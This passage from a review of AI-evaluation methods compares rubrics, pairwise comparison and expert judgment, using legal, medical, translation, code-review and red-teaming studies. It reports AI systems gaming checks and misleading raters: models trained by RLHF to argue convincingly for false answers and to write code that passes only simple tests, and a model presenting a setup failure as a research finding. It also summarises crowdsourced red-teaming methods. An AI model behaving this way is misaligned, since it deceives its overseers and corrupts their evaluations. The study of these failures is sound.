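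Their preference for the excellent output fell from 70.3% to 43.7%. The researchers interpret this with a simple model in which $L$ is the effect of being longer and $Q$ is the effect of everything else:

$$p_{\text{before}} = 0.5 + Q + L, \qquad p_{\text{after}} = 0.5 + Q - L$$

Solving the two equations gives 13.3 percentage points for $L$ and 7.0 for $Q$, so length accounts for about 66% of the original advantage over chance. The estimate is imprecise, and the 95% confidence interval for the remaining share runs from 6% to 57%.

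The model predicts that lawyers would choose the excellent output 57% of the time if both outputs were equally long. This is close to the rubrics' overall win rate of 54%, so comparison might have little advantage over rubrics when the outputs are equally long. But the researchers didn't repeat the rubric scoring with the lengths reversed, and rubric scores could also depend on length. A preference for longer work isn't necessarily a bias either, because a longer memo may cover more exceptions, and rewriting the weaker output to a target length may have improved it.

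There is also some doubt about whether the excellent outputs really were excellent. A lawyer with more than 30 years of experience judged the differences realistic, and GPT-5.4 preferred "excellent" to "good" in 69 of 100 test pairs. The researchers avoided more obvious differences, which would have made comparison too easy. But telling a model to do "excellent" rather than "good" work may change the style of its output as well as the substance. Real work is also uneven, and a memo can be precise but incomplete.

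Lawyers with at least 20 years of experience gained the least from comparison, measured by win rate. They favored the higher level in 55.7% of their choices and 50.6% of their rubric comparisons. For lawyers with four to seven years of experience, the figures were 74.3% and 55.5%. Perhaps the senior lawyers were less impressed by long answers, or disagreed with the intended order for good reasons. There were only seven senior lawyers, so the difference may also have more to do with those seven people than with seniority.

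The rubric results apply only to the rubrics Harvey supplied. When the researchers compared the lawyers' scores on individual positive criteria, about three-quarters of the comparisons were ties. Between "excellent" and "intermediate" outputs, the excellent output scored higher in 14.1% of comparisons and lower in 10.5%. The researchers also checked 84 items from five rubrics against the six ways in which quality varied. Most items matched at least one, predominantly completeness. Rubrics with more items on reasoning or judgment might have done better.

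Eight AI graders also followed the intended order more often when they compared outputs than when they used the rubrics. Claude Opus 4.8 had the largest gap, with a win rate of 0.890 for comparisons and 0.465 for rubrics. When GPT-5.4 used the rubrics, it gave better outputs more positive points but also larger penalties for errors and irrelevant material. Removing the penalties raised the share of tasks on which its average scores put "excellent" above "intermediate" from 37% to 83%. The better outputs may have lost more points because a longer answer gives a grader more to object to. Removing the penalties made almost no difference to the lawyers' results.

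These results don't measure whether the lawyers would have noticed a novel failure, because the researchers didn't plant any faults. A lawyer could have preferred a well-argued memo that cited an invented case over a plainer one with real citations.

### Checklists and global ratings in medical exams

Medical educators have compared checklists with overall ratings for much longer than AI researchers have. In their studies, experienced clinicians usually judge the performance of a trainee or colleague. A global rating is a single mark for the whole performance, much like a holistic judgment of an AI output.

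Dankbaar, Stegers-Jager and colleagues (2014), in *Assessing the Assessment in Emergency Care Training*, studied 144 doctors at the end of a two-week course in the Netherlands. Each doctor had 15 minutes to treat a simulated patient. An examiner used a checklist to record whether each critical decision, such as supplying oxygen, was correct and whether it was timely. The examiner also rated nine competencies and gave a mark out of ten for the doctor's ability to work independently. To measure agreement, eight examiners separately watched and marked recordings of 22 of the doctors.

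| Part of the assessment | Agreement (intraclass correlation) | Examiners needed for a reliability of 0.80 |
|---|---|---|
| Checklist, correct | 0.30 | 13 |
| Checklist, timely | 0.39 | 5 |
| Clinical competencies | 0.49 | 4 |
| Communication | 0.27 | 13 |
| Global rating | 0.50 | 4 |

Dankbaar and colleagues call the checklist the weakest part of the assessment and recommend replacing checklists with broader scales. Yet agreement was even lower on communication, which examiners rated on a scale, so replacing a checklist with a scale doesn't guarantee an improvement. The examiners came from different specialties, and discussions afterwards showed that they disagreed about which checklist items were relevant. Even with a yes-or-no item, an examiner has to decide what counts as doing it correctly.

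Checklist scores and global ratings diverged in one case, a patient in shock from blood loss. Doctors met only 40% of the checklist items on average, compared with more than 90% in each of the other three cases, but their average global rating was 7.44, about the same as in the others. Either the checklist included steps that the examiners rightly thought unimportant, or the examiners overlooked serious omissions. The study doesn't show which explanation is correct, and the same question arises whenever a rater likes an AI output that scores badly on a rubric.

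### Why experts can lose points

A checklist gives credit for working thoroughly, as beginners do. Suppose a checklist has ten questions for a patient with chest pain. A trainee asks all ten and scores 10, but fails to see what one of the answers means. An experienced doctor suspects the cause after three questions, confirms it with two more and starts the right treatment, but scores only 5. An examiner giving a global rating can reward the experienced doctor's accuracy. But the examiner might also be so impressed by the doctor's confidence that they overlook a skipped question about allergies, which would lose a point on a checklist.

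A concise AI answer can lose points in the same way. If a rubric lists 20 things a legal memo could mention, an answer that identifies the two that decide the case may score lower than one that mentions all 20 without saying which matter.

Some checklists do distinguish skill well. In *Objective structured assessment of technical competence in transthoracic echocardiography* (2013), Nielsen, Gotzsche and Eika had 15 interns, 15 cardiology residents and 15 consultants take ultrasound images of the same healthy man's heart. An expert who didn't know who had taken the images gave each set a global rating and then scored it with a detailed checklist. The physicians' level of experience had a correlation of 0.76 with the global rating and 0.74 with the checklist score.

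When a second expert rated ten of the sets, the two experts agreed much better on the total checklist score (0.95) than on the global rating (0.61). The checklist had them grade each aspect of each image from 1 to 5 rather than yes or no, and give 0 for a missing image. Agreement on the average checklist score was only 0.66, so the high figure for the total may partly reflect how easy it is to agree that an image is missing.

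One consultant scored 109 out of 440 on the checklist, almost exactly the median for interns, although no consultant received a global rating below 3 out of 5. Nielsen and colleagues don't explain the low score. The consultant may have skipped some images, which would lower the total sharply but might be reasonable when the heart is healthy.

Yes-or-no checklists work best for fixed procedures. *Reliability and Discriminant Validity of a Checklist for Surgical Scrubbing* (Canton, Foley and colleagues, 2022) tested a 22-item list for washing and then putting on a sterile gown and gloves. Two surgeons who watched recordings agreed almost perfectly on the total scores (intraclass correlation 0.99). The median score was 9 for novices and 21.5 for experts. Experts don't lose points for acceptable shortcuts because this procedure has none, and anyone who breaks sterility has to start again.

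Canton and colleagues also summarize a systematic review of checklists and global ratings in simulated medical exams. Agreement between raters was high for both formats and slightly higher for checklists. The formats were about equally good at distinguishing levels of skill and matching other measures of performance. Global ratings had the advantage of working across different tasks. The review is better evidence than any one of these studies, and it supports neither the general advice from Dankbaar and colleagues to abandon checklists nor the idea that checklists are always more objective.

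### Code that passes its tests

Programmers often check code with automated tests, which run it on chosen inputs and compare the results with the expected ones. The tests are a checklist written by people and applied by a machine. Before new code goes into a shared project, a maintainer (someone responsible for the project) normally reads it and decides whether to accept it.

METR (2025), an organization that evaluates AI models, gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects. The model's code passed all the relevant tests 38% of the time. METR staff read 15 of its submissions, four of which had passed, and judged that none could be merged without changes. They estimated that a person would need an average of 26 minutes to fix each of the four that had passed.

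The reviewers looked for five kinds of problem: wrong core behavior, too few tests, poor documentation, formatting errors and any other weakness in the code. A submission passed only if it had none of these. This method combines a checklist with an overall judgment, because the last category let reviewers reject code for reasons that nobody had listed. They found a problem of this last kind in two of the four submissions that passed the tests. One of the four also had a fault in its core behavior, which the tests were supposed to check.

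The reviewers weren't maintainers of the projects and knew that a model had written the code. METR (2026) fixed both problems in a larger study. Four maintainers from three projects reviewed 296 submissions by five AI models without knowing whether a person or a model had written each one. The tasks came from SWE-bench Verified, a popular benchmark that scores code with automated tests.

They also reviewed 47 pieces of human-written code that their projects had already accepted, and approved only 68% of them. Overall judgment was therefore quite inconsistent, even among people who knew the projects well. To allow for this, METR divided the models' approval rates by 0.68, so an approval rate of 34% would become 50%. Even after this adjustment, about half of the AI submissions that passed the tests would not have been accepted.

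Some rejections were about style or the project's conventions. In others, the code didn't solve the reported problem or broke something elsewhere in the project. The tests were meant to catch failures of this second kind but didn't cover these cases, which the maintainers found by reading the code.

The tests rarely made the opposite mistake of rejecting good code. Maintainers reviewed submissions that had failed the tests on 27 tasks and found this mistake on only one. Failing the tests was therefore strong evidence of a problem, while passing them was much weaker evidence that the code was fine. A rubric with well-chosen items could similarly catch clear failures before a person gives an overall verdict on the rest.

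Nobody independently checked whether the maintainers' rejections were right. The models also had only one attempt, whereas human programmers usually revise their code after comments. METR thinks better instructions could resolve many of the problems. The newest model in the study, Claude 4.5 Sonnet, is more than a year old, so the share of rejected code may be lower today.

### Meeting most of the criteria and failing the task

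The research group Epoch AI grades models on tasks from its own work. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe 11 tasks that the group gave to six models in October, including designing graphics and drafting short research articles. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra did best, each meeting 65% of the rubric items on average. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, write that Epoch would have rejected or revised the work on all 11 tasks if an employee had submitted it.

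A second round in November had similar results. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that none of the six models tested met the standard Epoch expects of its employees, not even the two that lead Epoch's index of benchmark scores.

The October scores come from rubrics, so they don't show what graders would have said with no criteria in front of them. They do show how much depends on the way an evaluator combines the items. An average lets strengths make up for weaknesses, but Epoch requires all the items before it will hand a task over to a model. If a task has ten independent items and a model meets each with probability 0.65, the chance that it meets all ten is

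$$0.65^{10} \approx 0.013$$

or just over 1%. Even if the probability for each item were 0.9, the model would meet all ten only about 35% of the time. Real items aren't independent or equally difficult, but the calculation shows how a model can meet most of the criteria and still finish almost no tasks acceptably.

An average also hides which items the model missed. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the output limit too low for the models it was testing, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models' abilities. A researcher who read only the rest of the report might have trusted this conclusion, which was an artifact of the setup.

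Requiring an output to pass every item is safer, but it means one badly written criterion can fail a sound output. Epoch seems willing to accept the models' work when it is good enough. It dropped a basic chart-making task from the evaluation because Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart in one try, and it now partly automates that step.

### Choosing a format for the purpose

Comparison is the best-supported method for ranking models or outputs. It took the lawyers less than half the time, and pooling many choices produced nearly the intended order. Evaluators should still check whether a simple feature such as length explains the result, and they need another way to find out whether the winner is good enough to use.

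A rubric is more useful than an overall judgment for diagnosis, because a developer can use it to see that a model keeps getting citations wrong. Item scores also give useful feedback to the person or model that did the work, if the items cover the real problem. In case they don't, an evaluator can also ask for comments, as METR did when it asked its maintainers for both a rejection category and an explanation in their own words.

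An audit has different requirements, because someone who wasn't there has to be able to check the verdict. Nagl argues that rubrics suit this purpose best, since an outsider can examine the standard, its application to each answer and the final decision. German examination law, which Nagl uses as an example, also gives some protection against a rigid rubric. Examiners can't mark a well-argued, defensible solution as wrong just because it differs from the model answer, and they may depart from a point scheme. Merits that the rubric's author didn't foresee raise much the same problem as novel failures, and in both cases somebody has to look for things the rubric doesn't list.

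Nagl proposes that an AI grader suggest a verdict on each rubric item, quote the relevant passage and flag solutions the rubric doesn't anticipate. A human examiner would then read the whole answer and decide the grade. It is unclear how well this would work, because researchers haven't yet tested whether examiners would correct an AI grader that was confident but wrong.

*JudgmentBench* suggests a simpler hybrid, in which raters read the rubric as preparation and then choose between two outputs. A lawyer would use the rubric as a reminder to check the deadlines and citations, but could still prefer the output with the lower score. The researchers didn't test this. Reading the rubric first might make raters more careful, or it might limit their attention to the listed items, as the experiments on visual search suggest it could.

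Raters could instead give their overall verdict first and fill in the rubric afterwards. The expert in the ultrasound study did this, finishing all the global ratings before starting the checklist. This order keeps the rubric from narrowing what raters look for when they form their overall verdict. But a rater who has already decided that an output is good may mark the individual items generously to match.

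## Experts, crowdworkers and the errors of free judgment

An overall verdict, whether it comes before or after the rubric, is useful only if the rater can judge the output well. The lawyers and code maintainers who gave such verdicts had both professional knowledge and the freedom to decide what mattered, so their results don't show how much each helped. This matters to a company that can't afford experts, because it can give crowdworkers the same freedom but not years of training.

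To find out, researchers would need four groups to rate the same outputs: experts with and without detailed criteria, and crowdworkers with and without them. Let $E_c$ be the accuracy of experts who have criteria and $E_f$ the accuracy of experts who judge freely, and let $C_c$ and $C_f$ be the same for crowdworkers. A study that compares only experts who have criteria with crowdworkers who have none measures

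$$E_c - C_f = \underbrace{(E_f - C_f)}_{\text{knowledge}} + \underbrace{(E_c - E_f)}_{\text{criteria}}$$

and its authors can't tell how much each part contributes. With all four groups, they could also see whether criteria help crowdworkers more than experts.

### Translators and crowdworkers

*Experts, Errors, and Context* (Freitag, Foster and colleagues, 2021) included three of the four groups. The study used news texts from a 2020 machine translation competition, with ten translations of each text, two or three of them by people. Crowdworkers scored each short passage from 0 (no meaning preserved) to 6 (perfect), and professional translators used the same scale. Other professionals highlighted up to five errors in each passage and labeled the type and severity of each error.

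In this error system, a major error adds 5 points to a passage's score, a minor error adds 1 and a minor punctuation error adds 0.1. A passage with a serious mistranslation, an awkward phrase and a stray comma therefore scores 6.1, and a perfect passage scores 0. The table shows some results for translations from English into German.

| Translation | Crowdworkers, 0 to 6 | Professionals, 0 to 6 | Professionals, error points |
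|---|---|---|---|
| Best human translation | 5.31 | 5.16 | 0.75 |
| Human paraphrase of a translation | 5.04 | 4.32 | 1.41 |
| Best machine translation | 5.11 | 3.95 | 2.02 |
| Worst machine translation | 4.85 | 3.32 | 2.99 |

On the same scale, the gap between the best and worst translations was 0.46 points for the crowdworkers and 1.84 for the professionals. The crowdworkers scored the paraphrase below two of the machine translations, and Freitag and colleagues think the crowdworkers preferred literal wording because it is easy to check. For translations from Chinese, the crowdworkers ranked a machine translation first and the two human translations second and seventh. The professionals ranked both human translations highest with either method.

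Using professionals instead of crowdworkers therefore made a large difference, while giving the professionals a detailed error system hardly changed how they ranked the translations. The error system had more effect on their scores for individual passages, where the correlation between the two methods was only about 0.5. The professionals gave three ratings per passage and the crowdworkers one, but this doesn't explain why the crowd's averages were so close together, since extra ratings would have made them more precise without spreading them further apart. Carelessness is harder to rule out, because random clicking would also give good and bad translations similar averages.

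The competition's own results differed even more from the professionals' error scores. Its crowdworkers ranked a human translation from Chinese last of nine, while the professionals ranked it second of ten. But the crowdworkers compared each translation with another English version and gave one score, whereas the professionals read the Chinese original and marked errors, so the difference cannot be attributed to expertise or instructions alone.

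Professional knowledge may matter because people without it cannot see some errors. *Attaining the Unattainable?* (2018) cites an earlier comparison across eleven languages in which crowdworkers gave machine translations higher scores than professionals did and corrected very little when asked to edit them.

Freitag and colleagues' error system also shows that detailed instructions needn't limit what a rater can report. The professionals had to mark every error they found and then choose a category, which could be "other". They used "other" for 0.5% of the errors in German and 0.1% of those in English. The rate may be low because the categories were nearly complete, or because the professionals put unusual errors into familiar categories. After an early trial exposed one gap, the researchers had added a category for passages too garbled to divide into separate errors.

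### Teachers and crowdworkers

Karpinska, Akoury and Iyyer (2021), in *The Perils of Using Mechanical Turk to Evaluate Open-Ended Text Generation*, gave crowdworkers and three English teachers the same instructions. Both groups scored short story excerpts from 1 to 5 on four qualities, each defined in one sentence. Reddit users had written 200 of the excerpts, and GPT-2, a 2019 model whose text often went off topic, had generated others from the same prompts.

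| Raters | Coherence, human and GPT-2 | Relevance, human and GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Crowdworkers, one kind of story at a time | 3.92 to 4.11, and 3.82 | 3.46 to 3.71, and 3.44 |
| Crowdworkers, both stories side by side | 3.83 and 3.39 | 3.49 and 2.70 |
| Teachers, one kind of story at a time | 4.38 and 3.73 | 3.82 and 2.54 |

The ranges come from three groups of crowdworkers who rated the human stories on different days. When crowdworkers saw only one kind of story, they scored GPT-2's stories about as high as the human ones. When they saw the stories side by side, they noticed much of the difference that the teachers had found without a direct comparison. A better format can thus make up for some missing expertise, provided that one of the two texts is sound.

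The teachers and crowdworkers differed in practice and care as well as expertise. The same three teachers rated both sets of 200 stories and said they needed 10 to 20 stories to settle on a rating standard, while most crowdworkers rated only one or two. Across the experiments, about 42% of the crowd's ratings came from people who typically spent less than 40 seconds on a story. But Karpinska and colleagues got similar results from three other teachers they hired online, and in *Can Large Language Models Be an Alternative to Human Evaluations?* (2023) teachers still preferred the human stories when human and AI stories were shown in random order.

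The teachers didn't know that a machine had written the GPT-2 stories, and they spent time trying to work out what the author had meant. They averaged 87 seconds on each of these stories, compared with 70 on the human-written ones. The crowdworkers' average fell from 135 seconds to 92, although different crowdworkers rated the two kinds of story. Slowing down when something doesn't make sense helps raters catch new kinds of failure. But the teachers also asked for a standard rubric, which Karpinska and colleagues considered especially important because machine-written text has different problems from human writing.

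### People who recognize AI writing

Current models write far better than GPT-2, so the teachers' advantage might not last. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025) studied people whose expertise comes from using AI. In *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, they asked freelancers to decide whether a person or an AI model had written each of 60 articles. They neither trained the freelancers nor told them which answers were wrong.

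Four of the freelancers never used AI for writing. They identified 56.7% of the AI articles and mislabeled about half of the human ones as AI, which is close to guessing. Five others often used AI for writing or editing. They identified 92.7% of the AI articles and mislabeled 3.3% of the human ones. The two groups were almost equally confident, averaging 4.03 and 4.39 out of 5.

The five frequent users then judged 300 articles, including some the researchers had paraphrased or disguised, and their majority vote was wrong only once. Five people are too few to show that every frequent user can do this. Russell and colleagues found one person who was almost perfect, then recruited four more with similar backgrounds, who did similarly well.

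The frequent users also explained each verdict. These were their most common reasons:

| Cue | Share of explanations | What they associated with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | 53.1% | Particular overused words, such as "testament" and "crucial" |
| Sentence structure | 35.9% | Set patterns, such as "not only … but also" and lists of three |
| Grammar and punctuation | 24.8% | Almost no mistakes |
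| Originality | 23.7% | Safe writing without surprises or humor |
| Quotations | 22.3% | Speakers who all sound alike |
| Clarity | 19.5% | Too much explanation or irrelevant detail |

The people who seldom used AI looked at some of the same features but drew the wrong conclusions. They treated any fancy word as a sign of AI, expected human writers to make fewer grammatical mistakes than models, and assumed neutral prose came from AI. Being free to choose their own criteria didn't help them, because they chose the wrong ones.

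Russell and colleagues also tested what happens when a text avoids every cue on a list. They paid the frequent users to write down their cues, turned these into a guidebook, and prompted OpenAI's o1-pro to write 30 articles that would get past a reader who followed it. The frequent users' majority vote still identified all 30 as AI-generated. The users noticed, for example, that the disguised articles gave people titles such as "Dr." much more often than human writers do. When GPT-4o was given the guidebook and reasoned step by step, it detected 86.7% of o1-pro's ordinary articles but only 3.3% of the disguised ones.

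People could therefore recognize more than they had managed to write down, much as a rater may notice a fault that the guideline omits. But the guidebook-only results came from an AI model that is now old, and a person might have applied the same list more flexibly. The frequent users also knew what question they were answering, which made their task easier than that of raters who look for nothing in particular.

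One of the five had caught all of Claude's articles but caught only 16.7% of the ordinary o1-pro articles and none of the disguised ones. This person took contractions and slang as signs of a human writer, and o1-pro used both. People who judge freely also have rules, though unwritten, and those rules can go out of date when the model changes. The majority vote held up because the others paid attention to different things, such as quotations or the flow of the article.

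### Placing the studies in the four groups

Experts and lay people may also want different things from an answer. In the 2026 study by Szymanski and colleagues, the five dietitians wrote an average of 1.2 criteria each about the safety of a diet before they saw any AI answers, and 2.0 more afterwards. The five lay people wrote none at either stage. Before seeing the answers, the lay people wrote an average of 1.8 criteria each about visual formatting, and the dietitians wrote none. The groups were small, and they were writing criteria, not rating answers. Still, a lay rater who doesn't think of safety when planning an evaluation seems unlikely to be the main safeguard against unsafe answers. Lay raters do sometimes notice something that experts' rules leave out, as some did in the study by Oesterling and colleagues.

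Several other studies tested raters without comparing them with professionals. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, gave some crowdworkers a list of ten error types and let others score answers by their own standards. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, asked paid readers and programming students to decide whether AI answers were correct. Morabito, McDonald and colleagues (2026), in *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product*, collected ordinary users' impressions of a model.

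| | Detailed criteria | Free judgment or a simple scale |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | Translators marking errors (Freitag and colleagues); lawyers with rubrics (*JudgmentBench*); psychiatrists with a described scale (Jafari and colleagues) | Translators on a 0 to 6 scale (Freitag and colleagues); teachers (Karpinska and colleagues); lawyers choosing between outputs (*JudgmentBench*); frequent AI users (Russell and colleagues) |
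| Crowdworkers and other lay raters | Crowdworkers with an error list (Hosking and colleagues) | Crowdworkers (Freitag and colleagues, Karpinska and colleagues, Hosking and colleagues); people who seldom use AI (Russell and colleagues); readers and students (Wen and colleagues); ordinary users (Morabito and colleagues) |

The programming students belong between the rows, since they knew how to program but weren't professionals. None of these studies had all four groups judge the same outputs. Comparisons that keep the instructions the same favor experts, or at least more careful and practiced raters. The effect of detailed criteria on crowdworkers is much less clear, because only one study gave crowdworkers such criteria.

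### Confident answers and missed errors

That study shows how badly crowdworkers can do even with a list of errors to check for. In 2023, Hosking and colleagues gave models hidden instructions to answer either cautiously or authoritatively, then had crowdworkers check the answers for each type of error. The researchers checked a sample themselves to estimate the true error rates. The table shows the share of answers that the crowdworkers and the researchers each marked as factually wrong, excluding refusals.

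| Style of answer | Crowdworkers | Researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No special instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Authoritative | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The crowdworkers reported the fewest errors where the researchers found the most, even though factual accuracy was on their list and they were told to check facts on Wikipedia or Google. This suggests that they lacked knowledge or effort, and removing the list might not have helped. The researchers knew the purpose of the experiment, so their labels aren't entirely neutral, but only a large bias could explain an elevenfold difference.

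The evidence against free judgment comes from crowdworkers who gave each answer an overall score by their own standards. Refusing to answer lowered the scores most, while factual errors lowered them much less. Assertiveness also correlated with higher scores (0.68), though good answers may tend to sound more assertive.

A list doesn't stop overall impressions from affecting the individual items either. As a check, Hosking and colleagues included some answers that belonged to a different question. Crowdworkers rightly marked these as irrelevant, but they also marked more of them as factually wrong or self-contradictory, though neither fault depends on the question. They seem to have found additional faults in an answer once they had decided it was bad.

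The list also appears to have influenced the overall scores. For almost every error type, the presence of the error was more closely related to the scores of crowdworkers who used the list than to those of people who never saw it. Part of this may be because crowdworkers kept their scores consistent with the errors they marked. If the effect is real, the list helps raters give known faults their due weight. Hosking and colleagues didn't test whether faults outside the list then counted for less.

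### Training a model to persuade its raters

Reinforcement learning can exploit these weaknesses. In 2024, Wen and colleagues trained small models to answer questions about long passages and to write programs. People then judged answers from before and after training without knowing which were which. Readers could see the passage and the model's argument, and had three minutes to choose between two possible answers. Students had ten minutes to judge each program and could run it.

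Training barely increased the share of correct answers, but people approved the answers more often. The table shows how often people accepted a wrong answer as correct.

| Source of the training reward | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| People's verdicts on similar arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| General preferences between chatbot answers | 46.7% | 70.2% |

The model had learned to pick out or invent supporting evidence and to build consistent arguments for false conclusions. The share of wrong programs that people accepted rose by 18.3 percentage points.

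The programming experiment is also a warning about checklists. In a trial, the students had typically checked a program with two or three simple tests. To imitate them, Wen and colleagues rewarded the model whenever its program passed the two simplest tests available, in effect a two-item checklist. The trained model wrote programs that passed the students' tests but failed elsewhere. They were also harder to read and contained fewer of the mistakes that people usually look for. A rater who checks such a model's programs for the usual mistakes may conclude that they are better, while the faults that remain are increasingly ones that nobody checks for.

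The time limits made the job harder, particularly for the readers, whose passages ran to about 5,000 tokens (pieces of words). The models were also far weaker than today's, but the later finding that lawyers often prefer the longer memo suggests that current developers still risk rewarding the appearance of quality.

### Ratings that follow expectations

A model's reputation also influences raters who know which model they are using. In a July 2026 study, Morabito and colleagues had 162 people work with one of six models on three tasks: producing an image, writing a message to an employer and inventing funny acronyms. For two-thirds of the participants, the introductory page described a stronger or weaker model than the one they were using. Some people using GPT-3.5, for example, believed they had GPT-5.

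Before using the model, people who expected a stronger one rated it more useful and more intelligent than people who expected a weaker one did. The difference shrank after they used the model for three tasks, but it did not disappear. The researchers then looked at what predicted the change in each person's ratings. In the table, a coefficient of 0.5 means that people one standard deviation higher on the predictor typically changed their rating by half a standard deviation more.

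| Predictor | Usefulness and ease of use | Intelligence |
|---|---|---|
| Quality of the finished work | −0.01 | 0.11 |
| Whether the model met expectations | 0.47 | 0.50 |
| Gain in the person's own confidence | 0.47 | 0.36 |

Neither coefficient for quality was statistically significant. GPT-5 graded the finished work, and its scores correlated at only about 0.30 with those of human raters, who agreed with one another no better. Noisy scores make a real relationship look weaker, so quality may matter more than the table suggests. But the same scores were good enough to show that stronger models produced better work, and users' impressions reflected little of this difference.

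The participants rated a model as a whole after using it, and raters looking for faults in individual outputs might depend less on expectations. Evaluators can still easily hide the model's name, as METR did with its code maintainers. In-house testers who know they are trying the company's newest model don't have this protection.

### Clinical judgment and mechanical rules

Psychologists were comparing free judgment with fixed rules long before language models existed. In *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), Paul Meehl reviewed about 20 studies of predictions such as whether a prisoner would reoffend or a student would succeed. The studies compared clinical prediction, in which a person weighs the information in their head, with mechanical prediction, in which a formula or table combines it the same way every time. The mechanical method was at least as accurate in nearly every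 study.

*Clinical Versus Mechanical Prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) combined 136 studies of human health and behavior. Mechanical prediction was about 10% more accurate on average. Depending on the analysis, it was substantially better in 33% to 47% of the studies, and clinical prediction was substantially better in 6% to 16%. The judges' experience made little difference.

A weighted rubric is a mechanical rule too, once someone has judged the items. This division of labor can work well when experts see the important details but are poor at combining them. In a 1972 study by Hillel Einhorn, pathologists rated nine features of biopsies from patients with Hodgkin's disease, a cancer, and also judged the overall severity. Their overall judgments didn't predict how long the patients survived, but a formula that combined their feature ratings did.

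However, these studies compared predictions with outcomes, such as an arrest or a death, and researchers often used past outcomes to set the weights. People who write rubrics for AI outputs usually have no such outcome to check their weights against. A formula also can't use information that was left out of it. Meehl gave the example of a formula that predicts, from a man's habits, that he will very likely go to the movies tonight. Anyone who knows that the man has just broken his leg should ignore the formula.

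A novel failure, as in the broken-leg case, is a rare fact that should change the verdict but that no rubric item covers. Letting raters overrule the rubric to account for such failures could still make their verdicts worse overall. Dawes, Faust and Meehl (1989), in *Clinical Versus Actuarial Judgment*, report that people who can overrule a formula tend to see too many exceptions and usually do worse than if they had left it alone.

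A little arithmetic shows how this happens. Let $p$ be the share of outputs with a novel failure, $q$ the chance that a rater flags such an output and $f$ the chance that the rater flags a sound one. The share of flags that are correct is

$$\frac{pq}{pq + (1-p)f}$$

If 1% of outputs have a novel failure, and a rater flags 60% of those and 5% of the sound outputs, then in 1,000 outputs the rater finds 6 novel failures and raises about 50 false alarms. Only about 11% of the flags are correct. If each flag automatically changed the verdict, the verdicts would become less accurate overall, although one dangerous answer can matter more than fifty unnecessary rejections. If each flag led to a second look, the company would check about 56 outputs to find 6 faults that the rubric had missed. Meehl's objection therefore applies much more strongly to letting raters overrule the rubric than to letting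 them report a concern.

### When to trust an expert's intuition

Daniel Kahneman had spent much of his career documenting errors of judgment, while Gary Klein had studied firefighters and nurses who made good decisions quickly. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), they tried to work out when each was right. They concluded that intuition deserves trust only when the situation contains regular patterns that a person could learn and the person has had long practice with prompt, clear feedback. They also warned that a person's confidence is a poor guide to accuracy, as Russell and colleagues later found with the people who seldom used AI.

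Frequent users of AI meet both conditions when they identify AI writing. A given model overuses the same words, and people who edit its drafts always know where the text came from. The reader whom o1-pro fooled had also learned real patterns, but they stopped being reliable when a new model arrived. Developers release new models every few months, so experience with an old one can quickly become misleading.

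Many raters get no useful feedback on their ratings. A programmer who rates code can run it and see it fail within seconds, but a physician who grades a chatbot's advice never learns what happened to a patient who followed it. The physician's medical knowledge is still valuable, but it comes from treating patients and reading research, not from rating AI answers. A crowdworker may get feedback from gold items, which have known answers, but only about the faults that the answer key covers.

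How far expert intuition helps with a novel failure depends on why the guideline omits it. If the profession knows the fault well and the guideline's author left it out, both conditions can hold. Pharmacists, for example, don't need a rubric item to learn which doses are dangerous. If a known fault appears in an unfamiliar form, experts may recognize it, but they may also rely on a cue that no longer works.

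Nobody has had practice or feedback with a fault that is new to everyone, but an expert may still notice that something isn't normal. Klein described a fire lieutenant who led his crew into a house to put out what looked like a kitchen fire. The water had little effect, and the room was hotter and quieter than it should have been. He ordered everyone out without knowing why, and the floor collapsed soon after, because the main fire was in the basement. He knew how a kitchen fire should behave, although he had no experience of this particular danger.

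Raters can use this kind of knowledge only if they have a good sense of what normal outputs look like, and some faults look abnormal only when they recur. A single goblin in a ChatGPT answer could be a harmless joke. The OpenAI researcher who asked colleagues to check for the word "goblin" had seen it several times, but a crowdworker who rated only one or two answers would have had no reason to mention it.

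## Open-ended and assigned instructions in red-teaming

Because red-teamers write their own prompts, their guidelines affect which faults appear at all. If everyone is assigned the same subject, no one will see the faults in other subjects.

Organizers of a red-team exercise want coverage, which means reaching every kind of harm on their list, and discovery, which means finding harms that aren't on it. They can assign each person something to try, which should help coverage, or let red-teamers choose, which many hope will lead to discovery. Anthropic and DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, ran three large exercises between 2022 and 2024 that differed in how much they assigned. The models tested are now far out of date, but the researchers published their instructions and a good deal about what people found.

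### Leaving the choice to crowdworkers

In *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022), Anthropic's researchers asked 324 US crowdworkers to talk with an AI assistant and get it to "say obnoxious, offensive, and harmful things". The instructions gave a few example topics and asked people to be creative, avoid obvious profanity and keep to one topic per conversation. The researchers deliberately didn't define harm. After each turn the assistant offered two replies, and the worker picked the one they considered more harmful. The workers made 38,961 attacks.

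Some of these attacks surprised the researchers, including small clusters of attacks involving animal abuse and subtle misinformation. Three reviewers read each of 1,000 conversations and gave it up to two of 20 topic tags. The list of tags drew on published taxonomies, industry moderation rules and the 100 most harmful conversations in the data, but "Other" was still a common choice. Ganguli and colleagues concluded that a fixed set of tags is unlikely to be complete. But reviewers might also choose "Other" for an ordinary attack that is hard to classify, so the number of "Other" tags doesn't measure how many failures were novel. The reviewers often disagreed about whether an attack had succeeded, with a kappa between 0.32 and 0.55 depending on the scale and on whether the red-teamer's own rating was included.

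Open-ended instructions also left large gaps in the data. About 50 workers made roughly 80% of the attacks, and some reused one sentence template, changing only a few words. Anthropic paid most workers a fixed sum for every five conversations, so reusing a template was a quick way to earn money. The models had been trained partly on Python code, but the researchers saw no attempts to obtain harmful code. They could have mentioned code in the instructions, but they had kept these loose to encourage creativity, and they say they don't know the right balance between guidance and freedom. Anthropic staff who tested the models informally found successful kinds of attack that were missing from the workers' data.

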